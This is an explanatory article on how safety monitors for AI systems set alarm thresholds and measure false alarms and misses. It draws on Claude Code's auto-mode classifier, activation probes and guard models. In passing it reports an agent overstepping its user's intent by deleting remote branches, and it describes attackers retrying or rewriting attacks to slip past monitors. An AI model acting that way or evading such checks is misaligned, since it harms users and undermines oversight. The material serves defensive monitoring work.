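# Choosing thresholds and label granularity for safety monitors

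## What does a safety monitor decide, and how are its errors counted?

A safety monitor is a system that watches another AI system and raises an alarm when it detects signs that something has gone wrong. It may score the watched system's inputs, outputs or internal numerical states. Depending on the setting, the software responds to an alarm by blocking a command, rejecting an image, handing control to a person or queuing a conversation for review. The monitor's builders have to decide how suspicious a case must look to trigger an alarm and what counts as a failure. Both choices affect how many failures the monitor misses and how often it raises false alarms.

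### Two monitors

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Its standard safeguard was to ask the user for permission, but users accepted 93% of the requests, and people who click "approve" all day stop reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing the human approver with a classifier, itself a language model, that reads the user's messages and the agent's next action, then allows or blocks the action. The classifier checks shell commands and web requests but not harmless steps such as reading a file. In one incident that it should prevent, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server, which the user may never have intended. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several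 paid plans.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a very different monitor, trained to predict whether an object detector has missed anyone in a camera image. The detector draws boxes around the people it finds and gives no warning when it overlooks someone. The paper labels an image unsafe if at least one person in it goes undetected. A detection counts only if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least half of the area they cover together.

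Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold to decide whether to raise an alarm. The camera monitor compares two numerical summaries of the same image, one from the detector's internal features and one from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. Its score is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Close agreement suggests that the detector represents the scene well, so a high score means "safe", and the alarm sounds when the score drops below 0.843. Many monitors use the opposite scale, on which a high score means "suspicious". Flipping the sign converts one scale to the other. From here on, a higher score means a more suspicious case.

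The Claude Code classifier has no such number to adjust because it answers only yes or no. Its designers set how cautious it is through the wording of its instructions. They instruct a fast check to "err on the side of blocking", and whatever it flags goes to a slower check, which they instruct to reason carefully.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Case is truly unsafe | Case is truly safe |
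|---|---|---|
| **Monitor raises an alarm** | true positive (TP), a correct alarm | false positive (FP), a false alarm |
| **Monitor stays silent** | false negative (FN), a miss | true negative (TN) |

The usual error rates are ratios of these four counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm. It also goes by the name true positive rate, or TPR.
- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which equals 1 − recall. Another name is false negative rate, or FNR.
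- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe cases that raise an alarm.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all cases that are unsafe.

Recall and the miss rate are calculated only from unsafe cases, and the FPR only from safe ones. A developer can therefore measure them on two separate collections of data, as Anthropic did. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the full classifier had an FPR of 0.4%, or about 40 needless blocks. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it had a miss rate of 17%, or about nine actions let through. With so few cases, the miss rate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The fast check alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

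Recall means little without the FPR, since a monitor that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later and larger test in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a recall of 89%. Paid human testers who saw the same commands in a permission prompt stopped 143, or 13.6%. This test contains no safe commands, so the FPR has to come from other data.

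"Recall" can also describe the watched system instead of the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues report as their main result that "person recall" rises from 64.3% to 84.5% at an FPR of 5%. This is the share of people the detector finds, counted only in the images that the monitor accepts. It is a sensible measure of the monitor's effect, but it differs from the monitor's own recall, which is the share of unsafe images that raise an alarm.

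### Which class is "positive"?

In the definitions above, "positive" means an alarm, and a truly positive case is an unsafe one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention for monitors of image classifiers and warns that the reverse also exists. The reverse is common in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. For instance, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) calls familiar samples positive and unfamiliar ones negative.

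The disagreement over which class is positive causes the most confusion with the popular metric "FPR at 95% TPR". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. For methods that rely on a classifier's own confidence, that share averages over 60%. In the terms used here, this is a miss rate above 60% at an FPR of 5%, and Dang and colleagues list the same quantity as a false negative rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, uses the same name but sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and measures the share of clean cases that set off the alarm. Because the first version measures misses and the second measures false alarms, a reader has to check which class is positive before comparing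 results.

### Rare failures and the base rate

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe. This base rate of 0.01% is realistic for some harms. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table gives the monitor's results at two settings.

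| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| FPR | 1% | 0.05% |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 70 |
| Missed unsafe conversations | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 12% |

At the lower threshold, the 1% FPR applies to 999,900 safe conversations, so a reviewer would open about 111 harmless conversations for every unsafe one. The higher threshold cuts that to about seven but misses 20 more unsafe conversations, and most alarms are still false. For half of the alarms to be correct at 70% recall, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.007%, which is the base rate multiplied by the recall. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is useless at this base rate because a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 99.99%.

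Writing π for the base rate, the general relation is

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

If the monitor and the kinds of cases stay the same and only the share of unsafe ones changes, precision changes but recall and FPR don't. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for detecting fraudulent websites, gives the same formula and notes that precision always drops as the base rate drops. With the Claude Code monitor's recall of 83% and FPR of 0.4%, about 68% of blocks would be correct if one action in 100 were dangerous, 17% if it were one in 1,000, and 2% if it were one in 10,000.

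Test sets often hide this because their makers fill them with failures. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors that flag agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The paper calculates that if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, one of its own detectors would have a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. By the formula above, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of about 80% on a test set split evenly between hijacked and normal sessions. With 2% of sessions hijacked, changing the share of normal sessions that resemble attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

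At a base rate of 0.1%, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of legitimate interactions pass has a precision of 47.4%. Since nobody knows the base rate exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests that a company can raise precision without changing the monitor by checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where the base rate is higher.

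### The ROC curve and what AUROC leaves out

The two columns of the table could come from a single monitor. If its threshold is above every score, no case raises an alarm, so recall and FPR are both zero. As the threshold falls, more safe and unsafe cases raise alarms, until all of them do and both rates reach 100%. Plotting recall against FPR at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random scores produce a diagonal line. A perfect monitor's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along its curve, and the choice of point depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

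AUROC is the area under this curve. It also has a direct reading, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen unsafe case and S⁻ that of a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 90% thus means that the unsafe case gets the higher score nine times out of ten, with ties counting half; 50% is chance. The measure needs no threshold and does not depend on the base rate, which makes it handy for a first comparison. The camera monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues reaches 92.9%, while three methods that look for unfamiliar images score between 52.5% and 54.3% on the same task. Those three had no examples of missed people to learn from, but the figures leave no doubt that unfamiliarity alone is a poor sign of a missed person on ordinary photographs.

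A monitor in use has one threshold, which must give a very low FPR when failures are rare. The part of the ROC curve below an FPR of 1% takes up a hundredth of the plot's width, so a monitor could catch no failures there and still have an AUROC of 99%.

Two monitors can have the same AUROC but very different recall at a low FPR. In a made-up example, both monitors have an AUROC of 90%. The first scores 80% of unsafe cases above every safe case and scores the other 20% at random. The second scores every unsafe case below the highest-scoring 10% of safe cases but above the rest. At an FPR of 1%, the first monitor has a recall of just over 80% and the second has a recall of zero.

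Real monitors show the same gap. Gao tested several that read a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. One of them, which also used the text itself, picked out high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 95.7%. At a threshold meant to keep the FPR below 5%, it caught 64% of them. Part of that loss came from a cautious threshold, which Gao had to set from only 69 negative examples and which gave an FPR of 0.7% on the test data. The gap was larger in a test where planted instructions tried to hijack an agent. A monitor with an AUROC of 92.2% caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. The sample is small, and the AUROC is for single attempts whereas each case groups up to ten of them, but a reader could not have predicted a recall of zero from the AUROC.

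The monitor with the higher AUROC can also be the worse one at the threshold an operator uses. When Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals to do well at FPRs below 10%, its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but at the threshold for a 10% limit its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR also fell. When the same method targeted a 5% limit, recall dropped from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on AUROC than for the retraining method. AUROC and performance at a chosen threshold often agree. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. But that comparison fixed recall at 95% and let the FPR rise as high as needed, which few operators facing rare failures can accept.

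The simplest fix is to report recall at a stated low FPR alongside the AUROC. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports recall at 1% FPR, along with a version of AUROC that puts the FPR on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%, so the low FPRs that matter in use carry far more weight.

All of these rates depend on what is labeled and what the label means. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports recall and FPR separately for short chunks of a conversation and for the whole conversation, which counts as unsafe if any chunk is harmful.

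## How should the threshold be chosen?

Choosing a threshold means picking one point on the ROC curve, and any choice implies how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The common rules differ in whether the designer has to state that number and in what the designer has to know: how bad each kind of error is, the base rate, accurate probabilities, or only a large collection of safe cases.

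### The default of 0.5

Many guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, output a probability that a text is unsafe. Their developers usually set the alarm to go off when this probability passes 0.5. This threshold makes sense if the probability is accurate and a false alarm is as bad as a missed unsafe text, since the monitor then flags whatever is more likely unsafe than safe. Neither condition can be taken for granted.

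In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested the default threshold on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for three models at different thresholds. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, both fine-tuned as guards, F1 peaked near a threshold of 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model that worked from instructions alone, tended to flag too much, and its results hardly changed with the threshold.

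F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of alarms and unsafe cases. One more alarm, on a case with probability *p* of being unsafe, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2*p* is larger than the current F1. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is therefore half of the best F1 and can never exceed 0.5. A best threshold of 0.1 would imply a best F1 of 0.2, but these two guards rank harmful prompts much too well for F1 to be that low. More likely, their scores understate the probability of harm. If so, lowering the threshold compensates for that error, and there is no reason to expect 0.1 to suit another guard or dataset.

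F1 is also a questionable target because it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe cases. A monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 67% if half of the test cases are unsafe and 95% if nine in ten are. When Dang and colleagues set thresholds for image-classifier monitors by maximising F1, 116 of 864 experiments produced a monitor that rejected every image. As remedies, they tried balancing the data before computing F1, or instead maximising the geometric mean of recall and 1 − FPR, which doesn't depend on the mix. Balanced F1 caught more errors and the geometric mean rejected fewer correct predictions, so the choice of measure partly determines the trade-off between the two.

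### Fix the false positive rate

Operators often know how many false alarms they can handle. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. An FPR of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts each day, and an FPR of 1.5% sends nearly 750. The team can choose an FPR that its analysts have time to handle, then score a collection of legitimate emails and set the threshold so that only that share scores higher. With 1,000 legitimate emails and a limit of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. This threshold also determines recall, which the team measures separately on known phishing.

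This rule is based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the decision rule with the highest recall within a given limit on the FPR. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more common it is among unsafe cases than among safe ones. The best rule raises an alarm on the evidence with the highest ratio, then the next highest, and continues until it reaches the FPR limit. This works because each extra kind of evidence that triggers an alarm adds some recall and some FPR, and the likelihood ratio is the recall gained per unit of FPR. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (Efendi, Dulek and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method requires neither costs nor a base rate.

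Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for an email or a conversation. A learned score does as well as the true ratio if it ranks cases in the same order; otherwise, a better monitor exists at the same FPR. The lemma doesn't guarantee that the best achievable recall is good.

Coarse scores also cause a practical problem, because a threshold can only fall between two of the values a model uses. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Across almost 40,000 emails, Claude used 11 different values and GPT-4o used 10, so thousands of emails shared a score. With FPR limited to 1%, the best permitted threshold for GPT-4o had an FPR of 0.1% and a recall of 56.4%. A lower threshold reached 88.7% recall, but its FPR was 1.5%, above the limit.

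The lemma's solution is to decide ties at random, which brought GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% at an FPR of 1.1% but left the outcome for 17.2% of the emails to a random draw. Randomness is a bigger problem with attackers, who can repeat a request until the draw goes their way, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Finer scores are a better solution. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three per email, they got 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%.

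### Minimise the expected cost

A designer who can put a price on each error can derive the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a case is unsafe, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

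*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is why 0.5 is the default. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and an alarm is worthwhile even when 999 in 1,000 such cases are harmless.

Correct decisions are rarely free, because someone may have to review a correct alarm too. In the general version that Efendi and colleagues derive, C_miss becomes the difference between the cost of a miss and the cost of a correct alarm, and C_false changes in the same way. The rule can also be written with the likelihood ratio and the base rate π. An alarm is then worthwhile when

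likelihood ratio > (C_false × (1 − π)) / (C_miss × π).

If the base rate is 0.01% and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 10, so the evidence has to be about ten times as common among unsafe cases as among safe ones. This is the same test as in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, except that the cut-off depends on how bad each error is instead of on an FPR limit. A team that fixes an FPR has therefore accepted some ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody has calculated it.

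The earlier example of a monitor that reads 1,000,000 conversations shows how to find that ratio. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one caught 20 more of the 100 unsafe conversations and added about 9,500 false alarms, or 475 for each extra catch. The lower threshold is therefore better if a miss is worse than 475 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the lower threshold's misses and false alarms are together as bad as about 20,000 false alarms, compared with 30,500 for the higher threshold. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the higher threshold is better, with a total of about 3,500 compared with 11,000 for the lower one.

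#### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The formula for *p* works only if the monitor's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about one in 1,000 cases scored 0.1% is unsafe. A monitor can rank cases very well by risk and still be poorly calibrated.

The most predictable cause is the training data. Suppose a guard model was trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts and is perfectly calibrated for that mix. If only one conversation in 10,000 is unsafe in use, and nothing else has changed, a score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.01%, and a score of about 91% corresponds to 0.1%. A designer who believes that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should therefore set this guard's threshold at 0.91. A threshold of 0.001, which the formula appears to give, could flag a large part of all traffic.

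Guard models have other calibration faults that are harder to correct. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. The best-calibrated guard, LLaDA-Guard, had an average error of almost nine percentage points (0.0875). With an average error that large, we can tell very little about whether scores near 0.1% are correct. Tasawong and colleagues expected middling scores for texts that their annotators had labelled "sensitive", meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, but three models often scored these texts as clearly one or the other.

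Developers can recalibrate scores after training. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's confidence levels with a single number, and isotonic regression maps scores to probabilities with a step function that never decreases. Neither method can reverse the order of two cases or separate cases with the same score. In the email tests, both methods led to the same decisions as the raw scores for Claude and GPT-4o. Claude's two lowest scores were 0 and 0.05, with no score between them to represent a probability of 0.1%.

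### Weight the error rates

Without calibrated probabilities, designers can choose the threshold using error rates measured on validation data held out from training. They assign each error rate a weight and pick the threshold with the lowest weighted sum.

Kramár and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, in this case those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weights were:

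- 50 for the FPR on ordinary benign prompts, such as everyday chat and coding requests;
- 5 for the miss rate on attacks;
- 2 for the FPR on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

The team reasoned that because attacks are very rare, the probe should almost never flag an ordinary user, but an occasional alarm on a hard negative is acceptable. Only two of the nine test categories, short benign prompts and short attacks, also had validation data. The threshold therefore depended on the weights of 50 and 5, and the weight of 2 affected only the test scores the team used to compare probes.

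These weights seem to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss. In fact they do the opposite, because the FPR applies to an enormous number of safe prompts and the miss rate to a handful of attacks. The expected cost per prompt is

π × C_miss × miss rate + (1 − π) × C_false × FPR.

Matching this to weights of 5 and 50 implies that one miss is as bad as (5/50) × (1 − π)/π false alarms, where π is the fraction of prompts that are attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a miss is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. If one in 100 is an attack, it is only as bad as about 10. Fixed weights therefore contain an implicit assumption about the base rate, and they give misses less relative importance on a service where attacks are more common.

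*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index for its guard classifiers. The index picks the threshold with the largest difference between recall and the false positive rate. This gives the two error rates equal weight, so at a base rate of 0.01%, one miss counts as much as almost 10,000 false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. The table compares the two weights for the probe design they selected, without the larger model that can recheck doubtful cases.

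| | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| FPR, short hard negatives | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Miss rate, short attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Miss rate, multi-turn attacks | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Miss rate, attacks rewritten to evade detection | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The higher weight halves the misses on short attacks but more than triples the false alarms on ordinary prompts. In a million prompts with 100 short attacks, it would catch about eight more attacks and add about 4,900 false alarms, or roughly 600 for each extra attack caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm does to the user. The team also tried scoring probes with hard limits on the false positive rate, but dropped this because the scores jumped at the limits.

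### Choose a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that keeps the FPR at 1% on one sample of safe cases may not do so on another, even if both come from the same source. In the email tests, Bista and colleagues used validation data to choose a threshold for Claude with a target FPR of 1%, but the FPR on test emails was 4.0%. A method called conformal calibration lowered the FPR to 0.8% and reduced recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For a fine-tuned BERT model, which produced 1,176 different scores, the conformal threshold lowered the FPR only from 0.8% to 0.6%.

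Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a closely related method, risk control, to text that a language model is still writing. Their scores measure safety, so their alarm sounds when a score drops. With the scale reversed to match the convention used here, the method has these steps:

1. A second model reads the output so far and gives it a suspicion score. It repeats this at every step, where a step may be a token, a stage of reasoning or a turn in a conversation.
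2. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score exceeds the threshold. All steps share one threshold, so an output sets off the alarm exactly when its highest score is above it.
3. The designers choose a limit ε for the false-alarm risk, which is the probability that a safe output sets off the alarm at any step. A long safe output has many chances to do so, and the definition includes all of them.
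4. They collect a calibration set of labelled outputs. For each possible threshold, they count how many of the *n* safe outputs would set off the alarm. Call this number *k*.
5. They keep only the thresholds for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most ε.
6. Of these, they use the lowest, since it has the highest recall.

The fifth step corrects for the finite sample. The plain estimate *k*/*n* is too low, so the method adds one hypothetical safe output that sets off the alarm. With 1,000 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, this allows nine alarms instead of ten. With fewer than 99 safe outputs, even zero alarms would not satisfy a 1% limit.

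The correction works because, if the next safe output comes from the same source as the calibration outputs, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1. It sets off the alarm only if it lands in the top *k* + 1 places, which has probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Ties can only lower this probability. This holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the scoring model.

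This guarantee holds on average across possible calibration sets, so the FPR from any one set can still exceed the limit. In the BERT tests with a 1% target, calibration sets of 100 emails gave an average FPR of 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some thresholds gave an FPR above 1%. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, and Bista and colleagues recommend using at least that many.

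Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stronger version. The designers pick a confidence level, say 95%, and calculate an upper bound on the FPR at that level. They use the lowest threshold whose bound stays within the limit. With 1,000 safe outputs and a 1% limit, an exact binomial calculation allows four alarms instead of nine, and the bound in the paper is slightly stricter. The extra certainty therefore reduces recall somewhat.

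#### How it compares with sequential tests

The obvious alternative is a sequential hypothesis test, which accumulates evidence over the whole output instead of reacting to one high score. Schirmer and colleagues compared their two thresholds with two versions of such a test, called e-valuators, which learn a separate statistical model for every step.

One experiment monitored solutions to mathematics problems and counted wrong answers as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A model trained to grade individual reasoning steps supplied the scores. Both simple thresholds kept the false-alarm risk within its limits, but one e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The e-valuators tended to catch more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the simple thresholds, which raised their alarms about halfway through. Early alarms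 matter when a monitor is meant to stop harmful text before a user reads it.

Two further experiments tested methods for detecting harmful text. On FineHarm, a dataset the scoring model had been specifically trained for, recall was close to 100%, and the simple thresholds did best. The other experiment used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, scored by Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard. Recall stayed below 80%, and one of the e-valuators did best. The quality of the scores evidently mattered more than the choice of method. When the team replaced the grading model with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation, recall at a false-alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

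The results support the simple threshold as a sensible starting point, but not yet for rare failures. The comparison of scoring models used limits from 5% to 50%, which are far too high for a base rate of 0.01%.

#### Guarantees against misses

A monitor with a low false-alarm risk can still miss many unsafe cases, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes about its own calibration procedure, which uses only safe cases. Guaranteeing a limit on the miss rate requires unsafe cases. The designers count the misses among *n* unsafe calibration cases, add one to both numbers as before, and use the highest threshold that keeps the resulting ratio within the limit. The same approach can control other losses that only rise or only fall as the threshold rises, such as the expected number of misses.

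Schirmer and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within its limits, but strict limits led to many false alarms. They know of no earlier monitor for language models with such a guarantee, and the e-valuators can't provide one.

Physical systems are a useful comparison because simulators can produce failures on demand. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft's sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. They calibrated it on 50 simulated flights that became unsafe, repeated this with ten such sets, and tested each monitor on 500 more flights. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit throughout. With only 50 unsafe flights, the smallest limit the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. It would be almost the same for the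 52 real overreaching actions in Anthropic's test of its Claude Code monitor.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* also uses a cruder rule, which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful case, so it misses none of them. With *n* known harmful cases, the miss rate for a new harmful case from the same source would be at most 1/(*n* + 1) on average, so the rule is more useful when the designers have more harmful cases. A single harmless text mislabeled as harmful can also lower the threshold and multiply the false alarms.

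#### What the guarantee assumes

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means the calibration cases and future cases are so alike that shuffling them together would make no difference. New users, new topics or new attacks can break this assumption. In one of the email tests, BERT had an FPR of 2.1% instead of 1% when its legitimate calibration emails came from a different collection than its test emails.

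The designers must also fix the whole scoring system before they calibrate it. If they later change the model or its prompt, they need to score fresh safe cases and choose the threshold again. The guarantee covers safe cases as a group, so an overall FPR of 1% can mean 0.5% for most users and 10% for the few who write about computer security.

### How much data does a low false positive rate need?

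A monitor that raises no alarms on 3,000 safe cases may still have a nonzero FPR. If its true FPR were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no alarms would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the FPR is below about 0.1%. In general, zero alarms in *n* safe cases puts the FPR below approximately 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) states the exact requirement. To guarantee an FPR below α with confidence 1 − δ, a designer needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) safe cases that played no part in training. For 95% confidence this gives:

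| FPR to guarantee | Safe cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These are minimums, and they allow only one threshold, at the highest score of any safe case, which may have very poor recall. A designer who wants a lower threshold must allow some alarms in the calibration set and needs more cases to compensate.

The choice of statistical bound also matters. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* uses a general inequality that covers every threshold at once. With 3,000 safe cases and 95% confidence, this inequality adds a margin of about 2.5 percentage points to the FPR, which is too large for a target of 0.1%. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points would take more than 1.8 million safe cases.

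Published false positive rates (FPRs) are often measured on far fewer safe cases. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports an FPR of 0.42% for a guardrail that screens requests to language models, based on one false alarm in 238 safe cases. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.01% to 2.3%, so at a million safe requests a day, the guardrail could produce about 100 false alarms or more than 20,000. Anthropic's FPR for the Claude Code monitor is similar, at 0.4%, but it was measured on 10,000 actions, so its interval is only about 0.3% to 0.5%.

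Safe cases are plentiful, and designers can take them from ordinary traffic, but they still need to check the labels. Among 30,000 random conversations with a base rate of 0.01%, about three will be unsafe. If those three stay in the "safe" pool, they will probably have some of the highest scores and will push the threshold up, because a target of 0.01% depends on a few of the highest-scoring cases.

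The main difficulty is collecting enough unsafe cases. By the same formula, a guarantee of at most 1% misses requires at least 299 of them, and at a base rate of 0.01%, finding that many by random sampling would take about three million conversations. Developers therefore write attacks themselves or generate them with another model. This gives them enough cases, but they can no longer assume exchangeability, because invented attacks may not resemble real ones. For most monitors, a guarantee on false alarms is therefore much easier to believe than a guarantee on misses.

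### What is left to judgement

Each rule turns some decision by its designers into a number, and none of them makes that decision.

| Rule | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | Whether both errors are equally bad and the scores accurate |
| Fixed FPR | How many false alarms are tolerable, and what recall is too low |
| Expected cost | What each error costs, and to whom |
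| Weighted error rates | The weights, and which kinds of cases get their own |
| Statistical guarantee | Which error to limit, how strictly, and which cases represent future use |

The hardest part of choosing a threshold is weighing false alarms against missed attacks, because the user whose work a false alarm interrupts is seldom the person whom a missed attack harms. Using a single threshold also means treating every alarm the same way. Bista and colleagues instead use several thresholds, each with a limit on the share of legitimate emails that reach it or a stricter one. The limits are 10% for review by an analyst, 1% for escalation to a specialist and 0.5% for automatic blocking that staff can reverse.

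For a monitor of rare failures, the most defensible procedure combines several of the rules. The designers set an FPR limit based on how many alarms they can handle, calibrate the threshold on fresh safe cases with the finite-sample correction, and then measure recall on the best unsafe cases they have. They can also calculate how many false alarms they would get for each additional unsafe case caught, and decide whether that is acceptable. If recall is too low at the permitted FPR, Bista and colleagues advise rejecting the scoring model, as they would reject GPT-4o's single-answer scores at a 1% limit.

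## What does a false alarm cost, and can a second check reduce it?

How bad a false alarm is depends on how the operator responds. The operator may refuse a request, ask a person, shut the whole system down or just have the watched system try something else. A false positive rate (FPR) that barely matters with one response can do severe damage with another. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. By the expected-cost rule, a monitor that refuses requests should raise an alarm when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. If the alarm instead causes a short delay that is a hundredth as bad as a refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.001%.

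Operators can therefore make a high FPR tolerable by choosing a milder response. They can also have a second monitor recheck each alarm before the system responds. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more accurate monitor that uses more.

### Milder responses

When Claude Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological capabilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing many were harmless. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026, Anthropic cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in its tests by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it.

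Such a broad monitor was tolerable because most users still got an answer from a capable model. It mainly hurt biologists, and Fable 5 remains unusable for professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. A stricter cybersecurity classifier caused similar problems for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

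Claude Code's auto mode uses several responses of increasing severity:

- A probe scans the web pages and files that the agent reads for planted instructions. Its alarm only adds a warning to the text the agent works from.
- An alarm from the action classifier blocks one action, and the agent looks for another way to do the task.
- After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user.
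- For a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

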